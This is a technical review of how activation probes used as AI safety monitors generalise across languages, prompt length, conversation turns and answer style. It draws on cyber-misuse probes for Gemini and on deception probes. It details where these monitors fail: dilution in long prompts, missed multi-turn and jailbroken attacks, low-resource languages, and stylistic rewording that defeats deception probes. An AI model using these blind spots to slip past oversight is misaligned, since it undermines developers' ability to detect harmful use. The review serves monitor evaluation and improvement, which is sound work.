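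Suppose a probe's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer sets the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate in English. In a hypothetical language A, every score is 1.5 points lower than in English. In language B, harmless prompts score the same as in English, but harmful ones score 1.5 points lower.

| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
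| Average score, harmful | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| TPR at the English threshold | 91% | 44% | 44% |
| FPR at the English threshold | 5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| TPR at the language's own 5% FPR threshold | 91% | 91% | 44% |

The probe misses 56% of harmful prompts in both languages. In language A, the FPR has fallen along with the TPR, which is a sign of a shift, and a lower threshold brings the TPR back to 91%. In language B there is nothing to gain from a new threshold unless the developer accepts more false alarms. A report therefore needs three things for each language: the AUROC, the TPR and FPR at the shared threshold, and the TPR at a threshold set for that language. (How to recalibrate the scores themselves is a separate matter.)

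The probe has an AUROC of 0.86 on the invented language B, about the minimum that Aziz and colleagues report for most languages. An AUROC of 0.85 shows that some information about harm is present, which is the claim they make most carefully, but it doesn't show that a new threshold would make the probe useful. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that a deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 had a TPR of only 0.30 at a 1% FPR.

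One or two examples per class can move a threshold in the right direction, but even 32 are fewer than the 59 negatives needed for a 5% limit on the false positive rate (FPR). The thresholds in this study also maximise F1, which combines precision and TPR, without controlling the FPR.

### Easy and hard negatives

The harmless prompts in this study come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones come mostly from collections of blatant requests such as AdvBench. A request for malware and a request for a recipe differ in topic and vocabulary, so a probe could separate them by detecting dangerous subjects, without detecting the user's intent.

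Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that easy negatives make probe results look better than they are. They trained probes on English prompts only and applied them to machine translations in nine other languages. The easy condition paired 200 harmful prompts from AdvBench with 250 Alpaca instructions. The hard condition used 450 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous and counterparts that are dangerous. A classifier using only prompt length reached an AUROC of 0.688 in the easy condition and 0.534 in the hard one, so length alone partly separates harmful from harmless prompts in the easy set.

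The table shows their AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use. The last row gives the macro-average across the ten languages.

| Language | Resource tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
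| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | mid | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | mid | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | mid | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |
| Macro-average | | 0.997 | 0.896 | 0.985 | 0.901 |

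Transfer looks nearly perfect on Qwen when the negatives are easy. Switching to hard negatives barely changes the scores for French and Spanish, but it lowers those for Swahili and Telugu by about 0.2 and brings Amharic close to chance. The average drop on Qwen is 0.017 for high-resource languages, 0.042 for mid-resource languages and 0.276 for low-resource languages. On Aya, the corresponding drops are 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251.

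No language scores close to the macro-average AUROC of about 0.90. Seven languages score at least 0.93 on Qwen, with a mean of 0.97, and three score below 0.80, with a mean of 0.71. The differences in detection rate are larger than the differences in AUROC. If the probe's scores followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 97% of harmful prompts in French at a 5% FPR, 67% in Hindi, 30% in Swahili and 8% in Amharic. An AUROC of 0.90 would correspond to about 55%. The macro-average also depends on which languages are included. Adding ten more languages with an AUROC of 0.99 would raise it to 0.94 without improving detection in Amharic.

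The two studies overlap on Qwen2.5-7B and eight languages, so we can compare the refusal rates with the AUROCs. Qwen refuses 85.1% of harmful prompts in French, 66.3% in Hindi, 22.9% in Swahili and 4.4% in Amharic, and the AUROCs with hard negatives fall in the same order. Across all eight languages, the two rankings differ only in that French and Spanish swap places, as do Arabic and Mandarin. The AUROCs with easy negatives are almost the same in languages where Qwen refuses 66% of harmful prompts and where it refuses 90%. The similarity between the refusal and hard-negative rankings makes it harder to believe that the representation is fine and only the threshold is wrong. It doesn't show that weak separation causes the missing refusals, because a model that is generally poor at a language could have both problems.

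### Translation and tokenizers

Bad translation could also explain the drops in AUROC. Balani and Panda used a fairly small translation model, NLLB-200 with 600 million parameters, for all nine languages. To check its quality, they translated the prompts back into English with the same model and compared them with the originals using chrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. Amharic has the lowest chrF, at 55.5, and the largest drop in AUROC. Without Amharic, the correlation between chrF and the drop is no longer significant.

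Their best evidence is a comparison of three languages with nearly the same chrF. On Qwen, the drop is 0.208 for Telugu (chrF 68.6), 0.039 for Arabic (67.7) and 0.019 for Vietnamese (67.6). They also calculate the correlation between resource tier and drop after removing the linear effect of chrF, which is 0.695 on Qwen (p = 0.038) and 0.709 on Aya (p = 0.032). These p-values are slightly too low because they match a test that ignores chrF as an extra variable. Allowing for it raises them to 0.056 and 0.049. The two results are also not independent, because both models received the same translations.

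chrF also can't detect the translation errors that matter most here. Many of the harmless prompts in XSTest depend on English idioms or double meanings, such as killing time or buying a can of coke. If a translation model renders "kill" literally, the Swahili sentence may be about an actual killing or may mean nothing at all. Translating it back can still recover the exact English phrase and give a high chrF. Rough translation does little harm in the easy condition, where a few words about malware or recipes are enough to separate the classes, but in the hard condition a single wrong word can change whether a prompt is harmful. Part of the drop may therefore come from prompts whose original labels are wrong in the target language.

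Another possible cause is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Its "fertility" is the number of tokens it produces per English word of the original prompt. On Qwen this ranges from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. High fertility spreads a word's meaning over many tokens, so a probe that reads only the last token may find a weaker signal. When the analysis includes fertility as well as chrF, the correlation with resource tier falls to 0.280 on Qwen and 0.419 on Aya. Neither correlation is significant, and neither is the effect of fertility. Fertility also probably isn't the whole explanation, because on Qwen it is about the same in Hindi (5.34) and Amharic (5.16), while the drops are 0.069 and 0.416. Nine languages are too few to separate three causes that tend to occur together.

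### How much the hard condition shows

The comparison has weaknesses beyond translation. Its two conditions differ in several ways, although Balani and Panda write that they differ only in how surface form separates from meaning. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench in one condition and XSTest in the other. The team also trained a new probe for each condition and picked the layer with the best English result. On Qwen, that was layer 13 for easy negatives and layer 23 for hard ones. On Aya, it was layer 3 for easy negatives and layer 20 for hard ones. Any of these differences could contribute to the drop.

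The non-English test prompts are also translations of the prompts the probe was trained on. A probe with more than 3,500 weights can fit 450 examples perfectly, so it might do well in French partly because a French prompt produces activations similar to those of its English original. The cross-validated English figures of 0.997 suggest that the probe generalises to new English prompts, but the French figure was not measured on new prompts. This flaw probably inflates the scores for the languages closest to English. It also makes the near-chance performance in Amharic more striking, because the probe failed even on translations of its training prompts.

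The description of the benchmark is wrong too. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones made by minimally editing the safe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. Balani and Panda say that the 200 prompts they label harmful are safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones, which would make both classes harmless and the AUROC meaningless. The prompt counts match the labels in the experiment, so the mistake is most likely in the wording and not in the data, though this can't be confirmed from the paper alone.

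The published 95% interval for Telugu, 0.666 to 0.899, raises a smaller doubt because it is more than twice as wide as 450 independent prompts would normally give at this AUROC, and the paper doesn't explain why. The intervals for Telugu and Swahili (0.725 to 0.843) exclude chance, but the interval for Amharic (0.496 to 0.601) includes it.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, ran a cleaner test of hard negatives, though only in English. He trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, froze the probes and their thresholds, and applied them to pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. Across five models, AUROC fell from 0.996–0.999 on ordinary test data to 0.701–0.860 on the 70 main pairs. At the frozen thresholds, the probes flagged at least 94.3% of the harmful requests but also 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless ones. The probe on the Llama model flagged 69 of the 70 harmless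 requests.

These scores had shifted upwards, the opposite of the shift in low-resource languages. The probes also separated positive and negative cases less well, so new thresholds did not solve the problem. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the others, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was still between 22.9% and 32.9%.

The 250 safe XSTest prompts that serve as hard negatives in the language study also made up the harmless part of his ordinary test data. There they were easy to separate from the harmful AdvBench prompts, with an AUROC of at least 0.996. They become hard only when the harmful prompts resemble them too. A report that describes the test data only as "XSTest" is therefore incomplete, because an AUROC depends on the positives as much as on the negatives.

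Results also depend on the probe's training data. In English, a probe trained on XSTest separates the two classes almost perfectly. Schwarz also found that training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in the three models he tried it on. So a fall in AUROC on hard negatives may mean only that the probe learned the wrong distinction.

### Probes trained in the target language

The same caution applies to the conclusion that the representation degrades in low-resource languages. An English probe measures one direction in the activations. If a model represents harm along a different direction in Swahili, the English probe will fail even though a probe trained on Swahili would succeed. Distinguishing a degraded representation from a different direction requires a probe trained and tested within each language, on hard negatives.

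Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, come closest to this. They rewrote 385 AdvBench prompts as harmless requests with the same sentence structure and similar length, translated both versions into 17 other languages, and cross-validated separate probes in each language. They grouped the languages into four tiers, from high-resource languages such as English and French (Tier 1) to languages such as Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní (Tier 4). On all three models they tested, the AUROC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in Tiers 1 to 3. It was lower in Tier 4, and approached chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

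Refusals declined earlier than the AUROC did. With ordinary translations, Llama complied with about 8% of harmful prompts in Tier 1 and over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. The team also tested three other ways of rewriting the prompts. Across all four versions, the models mostly refused in 75% to 80% of language-version combinations in Tier 1 and 75% to 88% in Tier 2, but only 31% to 50% in Tier 3.

Tier 3 therefore fits the account of Aziz and colleagues, because the activations distinguish the two classes where the models often fail to refuse. In Tier 4 the activations seem to distinguish them less well. Swahili is in Tier 3 here, where probes trained within each language reach at least 0.85, but the English probe reached only 0.786 on Qwen with the XSTest prompts. The prompts differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a difference in probe direction between English and Swahili could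 explain the gap. Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between their probes' directions in English and in other languages. It was 40 to 65 degrees in Tier 1 and close to a right angle in Tier 4, where an English probe would detect almost nothing.

Their harmless prompts are hard only in that they keep the sentence structure of the harmful ones. For example, a request for a letter that incites violence becomes a request for a letter that encourages peace. The violent vocabulary is gone, so a probe could still succeed by detecting violent words. XSTest keeps the alarming words in both classes, so a probe that does well on one set may not do well on the other.

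Two smaller studies suggest further reasons an English probe might fail. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) examined Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir on Qwen2.5-14B. The refusal signal aligned best with the English one around layers 35 to 40 in Bashkir and layers 20 to 25 in Tajik, while the standard procedure uses layer 30. A team that picks its layer on English data may therefore probe the wrong layer for another language. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers correct translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then measured how much of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts seen in English remained along the English direction. Less than 10% remained in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% remained for Swahili on Llama.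 Bad translation is unlikely to explain the low figures, but Oppong and colleagues warn that the way the tokenizer splits words, especially in Amharic, may distort the measurements.

### Crossing language with the type of negative

The claim that some information about harm survives in low-resource languages is reasonably well supported, though Amharic and the Tier 4 languages in Minionese are doubtful cases. The claim that a new threshold is enough is supported only for harmless prompts that look nothing like harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues tested their probes on two more collections of harmful prompts, with good results for Gemma, but they again used Alpaca instructions as the harmless prompts. Balani and Panda report only AUROCs, which can't show how much of the failure a new threshold would repair.

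The weakness appears only in the cells that combine a low-resource language with hard negatives, so a breakdown by language or by type of negative alone would not have shown it. With easy negatives, every language on Qwen scores at least 0.977. Switching to hard negatives lowers the average score across languages by 0.10, but seven languages lose less than 0.07 and three lose 0.20 or more.

A developer can avoid repeating the confounded comparison in such a table by keeping the probe, its layer, its threshold and the harmful prompts the same and changing only the harmless prompts. Each language then has one TPR and two FPRs, one for everyday requests and one for requests that sound dangerous. The AUROC for each combination of language and harmless request type, and the TPR at a threshold set for that language, show whether the threshold causes the differences between languages.

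Ten languages and two types of negative make 20 cells. Certifying a 5% FPR in every cell takes at least 1,180 harmless prompts in total, and certifying a 1% FPR takes at least 5,980. Native speakers should write the hard negatives from scratch where they can, because a harmless question that sounds dangerous in English may not sound dangerous in Amharic, and Amharic has its own harmless phrases that sound dangerous.

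## Results by conversation length and number of turns

A probe trained on short prompts can fail on long ones in any language. Depending on how it combines token scores, it may miss nearly all harmful requests in long prompts or flag most harmless long prompts. The clearest evidence comes from a January 2026 study of cyber misuse probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

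### Nine slices and one threshold

The study's nine test slices differ in length, number of turns and intent. The team trained its probes on five of these kinds of case and set the thresholds on only two.

| Slice | Contents | In training data | In threshold data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short everyday requests | Ordinary chat and coding | yes | yes |
| Short hard negatives | Harmless security questions | yes | no |
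| Multi-turn hard negatives | Harmless security conversations | yes | no |
| Long everyday requests | Coding requests with whole codebases attached | no | no |
| Short attacks | Harmful requests under 10,000 tokens | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that become malicious gradually | yes | no |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests among codebases | no | no |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks disguised by published methods | no | no |
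| Automated red teaming | Short attacks disguised by a language model | no | no |

The long everyday prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit of about a million. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Even the slices that occur in all three sets differ in content between them. For example, the everyday requests in the test set all involve coding, while none in the validation set do.

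With the study's weights, the threshold for each probe is the one that minimises

(50 × FPR on short everyday requests + 5 × miss rate on short attacks) / 55

on the validation data. The team also trained each probe from 100 random starting points, called seeds, and kept the seed with the lowest value of this error. No long prompt or multi-turn conversation influenced either choice, so the results on long prompts show what happens to a threshold carried over from short ones.

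### Why length breaks a probe

A prompt of n tokens gives the probe n activation vectors. A linear probe can score each token as s_j = w · x_j, but it then has to combine the n scores into one. The study compares several ways to do this.

- The mean probe takes (s_1 + … + s_n) / n. Averaging the activations first, as in the simplest probe, gives the same result.
- An attention probe takes a weighted average, Σ a_j × s_j. The weight a_j is e^(r_j) divided by the sum of e^(r_k) over all tokens k, where r_j is a second learned score for how relevant token j is.
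- A maximum-based probe takes the highest s_j.
- A windowed probe averages the scores within every run of neighbouring tokens of a fixed length and takes the highest average.

Suppose a probe flags a prompt when its mean token score is above 0. A harmful passage has 100 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −2. In a prompt of 150 tokens, the mean is (400 − 100) / 150 = 2.0, and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the mean is −1.4, and the probe misses it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is −1.9993, which is only 0.0007 above the mean for a harmless prompt. A separate threshold for long prompts would hardly help, because the average score of ordinary code is likely to vary between prompts by much more than that.

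Attention weights delay this dilution but don't prevent it. If relevance scores are 5 points higher in the passage than elsewhere, the passage gets 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 1.6% in one of 900,000. The gap would have to be 9.1 points for the passage to keep half the weight in the longer prompt. Training on short prompts doesn't push the gap that high, since 5 points already give the passage nearly all the weight in those prompts.

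Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, as each extra check does in a long agent task. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, the false positive rate is 0.1% for 1,000-token prompts and 59% for 900,000-token prompts.

A new threshold can repair the max probe's failure more easily than the mean probe's. If harmless token scores follow a bell curve, the max probe's threshold for a 1% FPR rises from 4.3 standard deviations above the mean at 1,000 tokens to 5.6 at 900,000. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) derives a similarly slow growth for a language model's own attention, where the margin by which a piece of evidence must stand out grows with √(log N) for N distractors. For the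 mean probe, the passage's scores would have to exceed the harmless average by 900 times as much to have the same effect on the longer prompt.

McKenzie and colleagues introduced the windowed probe, which is a compromise. A passage of 100 tokens fills a window of ten however long the prompt is, and one odd token has less influence because the probe averages it with its neighbours. Kramár and colleagues added attention weights within each window of ten tokens. They also tested a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token and a quarter to the one before, so its highest value is close to a plain maximum. The running average flagged 13.6% of the long everyday prompts.

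Longer answers also favour the maximum in hallucination detection. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways to combine token scores when answers are limited to 256 or 1,024 tokens. Taking the maximum gave the highest average AUROC in all six combinations of model and length limit, and on the Mistral-Nemo model its lead over the mean grew from 8.1 points at the shorter limit to 12.1 at the longer one. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) follows probe scores through a model's written reasoning and finds that the running mean becomes less responsive as the text grows. Scores from the latest token alone fluctuate too much, changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next.

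### Results on the nine slices

The table gives FPRs for the four harmless slices and miss rates for the five attack slices. The maximum-based probe in the fourth column has 20 heads, which are parallel sets of weights. It takes the highest token score from each head and adds those 20 scores.

| Slice | Mean, linear | Attention | Maximum, 20 heads | Windowed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, short everyday requests | 1.05% | 0.3% | 1.12% | 0.7% |
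| FPR, short hard negatives | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.04% | 6.71% |
| FPR, multi-turn hard negatives | 8.20% | 3.28% | 9.84% | 11.48% |
| FPR, long everyday requests | 0.5% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 1.23% |
| Miss rate, short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 9.51% | 8.58% |
| Miss rate, multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 35.91% | 20.85% | 26.25% |
| Miss rate, long attacks | 99.13% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.03% |
| Miss rate, known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 7.61% | 2.41% |
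| Miss rate, automated red teaming | 47.56% | 43.39% | 38.52% | 42.46% |

The four probes look broadly similar on short attacks and short everyday requests. On long prompts, the mean probe misses 99.1% of attacks and the attention probe misses 87.9%. The maximum-based probe catches every attack but flags 82.1% of harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues say the attention probe raises too many false alarms on long inputs, but in their published results it raises none and misses most attacks, which is what dilution would produce.

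The maximum-based probe's scores seem to have shifted upwards on long prompts while still partly separating attacks from everyday requests. In an appendix, the team repeats the analysis with a weight of 1 instead of 5 on missed attacks, which leads to stricter thresholds. The FPR on long everyday requests falls from 82.1% to 23.4%, while the miss rate on long attacks rises only from 0% to 0.9%. The miss rate on short attacks roughly doubles, from 9.5% to 18.3%, so it would have been better to use a stricter threshold for long prompts only. The change in weights isn't the only possible cause of these differences, because the weights also affect which seed the team keeps, and maximum-based probes varied a lot between seeds. With 10 heads instead of 20, the same design flagged only 7.8% of the long everyday prompts.

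The team selected the windowed attention probe for further experiments. It performs well on long conversations, with a miss rate of 3.0% and an FPR of 1.2% on the two long slices, but it misses 26% of multi-turn attacks. In these attacks the intent becomes clear only over several turns, so there may be no ten-token passage that reveals it, although activations late in a conversation do carry information about earlier turns. The training data may also contribute, since only 41 of the 3,175 examples in the published training mixture are multi-turn attacks.

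An attention probe that the team trained partly on long prompts misses 1.3% of long attacks and flags 1.2% of long everyday requests, so the plain attention probe's failure on long prompts comes from its training data more than its design. The probe trained partly on long prompts still misses 29.3% of multi-turn attacks. Training on long prompts also cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team looked for designs that generalise from short data.

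Kramár and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. It takes six different probes to get the lowest error rate in every slice. They suspect they found this because they tested a wider range of distributions than earlier studies, and they attribute the large differences within each slice to how closely offensive security work resembles legitimate security work. The shared threshold probably contributes too. One maximum-based probe has the lowest miss rate on four of the five attack slices and misses 8.4% of short attacks, against a best of 8.1%, but it also flags 44.0% of long everyday requests and 70.5% of multi-turn hard negatives. Any probe will have few misses and many false alarms if its threshold is too low for a slice. Comparing miss rates at the same FPR within each length would show how much of the difference comes from the probes themselves.

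Some of the differences in the table are also too small to interpret. The published rates are consistent with 61 multi-turn hard negatives, of which the windowed probe flagged seven and the 20-head probe six. The 95% interval for seven of 61 is 5.7% to 21.8%. The rates for long attacks are consistent with 231 cases, although the paper's list of dataset sizes gives 1,718. The gap between 99.1% and 3.0% is large enough to interpret with either count.

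### Length, dilution and position

The Gemini study compares prompts under 10,000 tokens with prompts near a million, so it can't show where between them a probe starts to fail. Its long prompts are also mostly code, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of content. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) raises the same objection to many studies of how language models perform on long inputs. In its experiments, adding neutral text does not reduce performance on retrieval tasks, and most of the drop comes from passages that compete with the right answer.

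Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated some of these causes by hiding a short safe or unsafe passage in neutral Wikipedia text at eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 15 configurations of guardrails, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Guardrails read text rather than another model's activations, so the results don't carry over directly to probes, but dilution affects guardrails too. Between the shortest and longest lengths, the share of unsafe passages caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe passages accepted fell by only 1.3 points. Individual guardrails differed greatly, with LlamaGuard3-8B falling from 66.1% to 14.5% and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B from 83.7% to 68.9%.

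In a second set of prompts, Chen and colleagues repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the whole length. Detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5% as these prompts grew longer, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% when neutral text filled the space. They conclude that dilution causes most of the fall. The 18-point fall without dilution may understate the effect of length, because repeating a harmful passage also gives a guardrail more chances to detect it. A further test supports their conclusion. On six of the guardrails, deleting everything except the unsafe passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%, but keeping the same amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24.0%.

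The position of the passage can also matter. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth of a long text, but Claude-4.5-haiku's accuracy on questions that needed inference fell to nearly 50% for facts in the middle. The study tested reading rather than probes, but a probe depends on activations from a model that may process the middle of a text less well. Kramár and colleagues put the harmful request at three positions in their long prompts but report a single miss rate for all of them.

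### When a conversation reverses the scores

Longer conversations can dilute a signal or add false alarms, but in both cases positive tokens still tend to score higher than negative ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a conversation can reverse this order.

They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and with yes/no questions, half of which have "yes" as the true answer. They presented each question with both answers, recorded the activations at the answer token, and trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. The training questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The team then put the same questions, and others about the topic of a conversation, at successive points in that conversation. It summarised the results as

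margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)],

where φ is the probe's score before the function σ and the sum runs over all questions q. A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that false answers do.

In a first test, a user announced an "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The margin on held-out generic questions was negative within three turns. The probe might have tracked the answer the model expected to give instead of the true one, so the team added opposite-day examples to the training data for its main experiments.

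This more robust probe still reversed when the team replayed two existing conversations to the model, one about whether it is conscious and one about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same on generic questions but turned negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The share of questions the model answered correctly followed the same pattern.

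| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

This makes the probe a poor detector of false statements, because it starts to score them as true at about the point where the model starts to make them. Changing the threshold can't fix this, since the probe ranks false statements above true ones. Test questions about general facts wouldn't reveal the problem, even at the end of the conversation.

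Several follow-up experiments suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the amount of text. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin flipped each time the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. After the chakras conversation, a single extra exchange in which the model criticised its own answers moved the margin most of the way back to zero. A conversation with Gemma itself gave similar results to the replayed ones. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B version and barely visible in the 4B version.

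The evidence is limited to a few conversations, some of which Lampinen and colleagues chose because they were dramatic. The percentages for consciousness appear to come from only 22 questions, and some philosophers would dispute the correct answers. The team reproduced the opposite-day result on Qwen3 14B, but that model answered the consciousness questions at about chance level even without a conversation, so it provided no baseline for the main experiment. The team also notes that asking a question may change the role the model is playing. However, *Representations in Motion* (2026) cites several studies with similar findings, in which representations reorganise as context accumulates.

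Probes don't always break down like this. *Don't Ask* (2026) tests probes for four states, such as interest and impulsivity, in eight models over ten turns. After the first turn, the probes still separated conversations in which the model was told to show a high level of a state from those in which it was told to show a low level. They did so in all 32 combinations of model and state, and significantly in 31. For two of the states, the separation was smaller than at turn 1. For interest, it fell from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations. Average scores also drifted, mostly between the first two turns. For wellbeing, they fell by 0.63 standard deviations from turn 1 to turn 10, but by only 0.17 from turn 2 onwards. A threshold set on opening messages may therefore be slightly off for the rest of the conversation, which is a far milder problem than a reversal.

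### How to cut the slices

A conversation can be long in tokens or in turns, and the Gemini results show that a probe can work on one kind and fail on the other. A single pasted document can have more tokens than a conversation of twenty turns. Developers should therefore record token count and number of turns separately, along with where the relevant passage is and how much of the prompt it fills.

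Token bands should grow by a constant factor, because dilution depends on ratios. Bands that end at 1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens, with a sixth for anything longer, would cover the range that the Gemini study leaves open. Each band needs its own harmless prompts, so certifying a 5% FPR in all six takes at least 354 harmless prompts in total, and certifying a 1% FPR takes at least 1,794. Harmless and harmful prompts in the same band should contain the same kind of filler, so that the developer can calculate an AUROC for that band. Using the same harmful passages in every band keeps changes in content from looking like effects of length. Language can also affect which band a request falls in, because the same request can take several times as many tokens in Telugu as in Mandarin.

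For the positives, the report should give the relevant passage's share of the tokens and its position, for example by quarter of the prompt. This requires no additional everyday negatives, since everyday prompts have no relevant passage to locate. For a mean or attention probe, the passage's share is probably more informative than its position. In the LongGuard tests, guardrails caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts when the passage made up at least half of the text and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%.

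For conversations, the report should give the TPR and FPR at fixed turns, such as the first, second, fifth and tenth, using one frozen threshold. Each turn needs its own label, because a conversation that becomes malicious at turn six is still harmless at turn two. Given Lampinen and colleagues' results, late turns also need to be tested with cases about the conversation's own topic as well as unrelated ones. Long conversations are rare in collections such as *WildChat*, so a modest random sample won't contain enough of them.

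The report must also state what text the probe is given at each turn. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests a detector that flags a conversation if any turn scores above the threshold. When the detector scored each user message alone, it flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. When it scored each message together with the user's earlier ones, those rates fell to 22.0% and 4.2%. The percentages are consistent with 82 harmless and 142 harmful conversations, which would mean that false alarms fell from 42 to 18 and misses from nine to six. The drop in false alarms is convincing, but the drop in misses could easily be chance.

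## Results by format, topic and kind of positive case

Good results across topics can be misleading if the positive and negative cases also differ in some other way that is the same for every topic. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about science and history. But all the lies came from one roleplay template and all the honest answers came from plain questions, so the probe may only have learned to recognise the template.

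### One template in three topics

Nyoma used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and collected an honest answer and a lie about each of 12 facts per topic. Nyoma trained a probe on each of the three topics, using last-token activations from about 70% of the way through the model's layers, and tested it on the other two. All six AUROCs were 1.000.

Nyoma points out the problem with the template. A rule that flags any prompt containing the words "fiction game" would also score 1.000 in all six tests, and adding a fourth or fifth topic would only have produced more scores of 1.000. The experiment needed honest answers inside the roleplay, or lies outside it, to show what the probe had learned. If the probe flagged honest answers inside the roleplay, it would be detecting the game rather than dishonesty.

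A later experiment in the same paper varies the format. It adds a bluffing game, in which the model has to make the user believe something false. It also uses a different probe, which describes each activation by its similarity to the activations from 48 neutral prompts, so that a probe trained on one model can run on another. When the probe was trained on one model family and tested on another, its mean AUROC was 0.933 if the format stayed the same and 0.821 if the format changed too. Within a family, the mean AUROC was 0.873 when the format changed. The drop from 0.933 to 0.821 suggests that format matters for these probes in a way that topic did not. Even 0.821 may overstate how well the probe transfers between formats, because both formats present the lie as part of a game.

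Prompt length is a further problem because the lie prompts are longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, the AUROC of a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so honest answers almost always scored higher than lies. The AUROC for transfer between Qwen and a third model, SmolLM2, stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. Phi-3 seems to react unusually strongly to the padding itself, but Nyoma leaves the question open.

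### Eight changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) varied the format much more widely. The experiments used four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from one to 27 billion parameters. Kumar asked the models factual questions under a system prompt (a standing instruction) that called for either honest or deliberately false answers. Probes trained on these answers reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on test answers of the same sort. Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples of each.

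The first four columns of numbers below give results for probes trained on plain answers only. The last two come from a second experiment on the 27B model, in which the probes read layer 34 instead of layer 27. For the last column, Kumar added four of the styles, marked with an asterisk, to the training data.

| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B, layer 27 | 27B, layer 34 | 27B, layer 34, varied training |
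|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pirate* | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Formal academic* | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 | 0.876 | 1.000 |
| Robotic* | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Poetic* | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.613 | 0.487 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| Shakespearean | 0.657 | 0.865 | 0.643 | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
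| Childlike | 0.727 | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.681 | 0.823 | 0.592 | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
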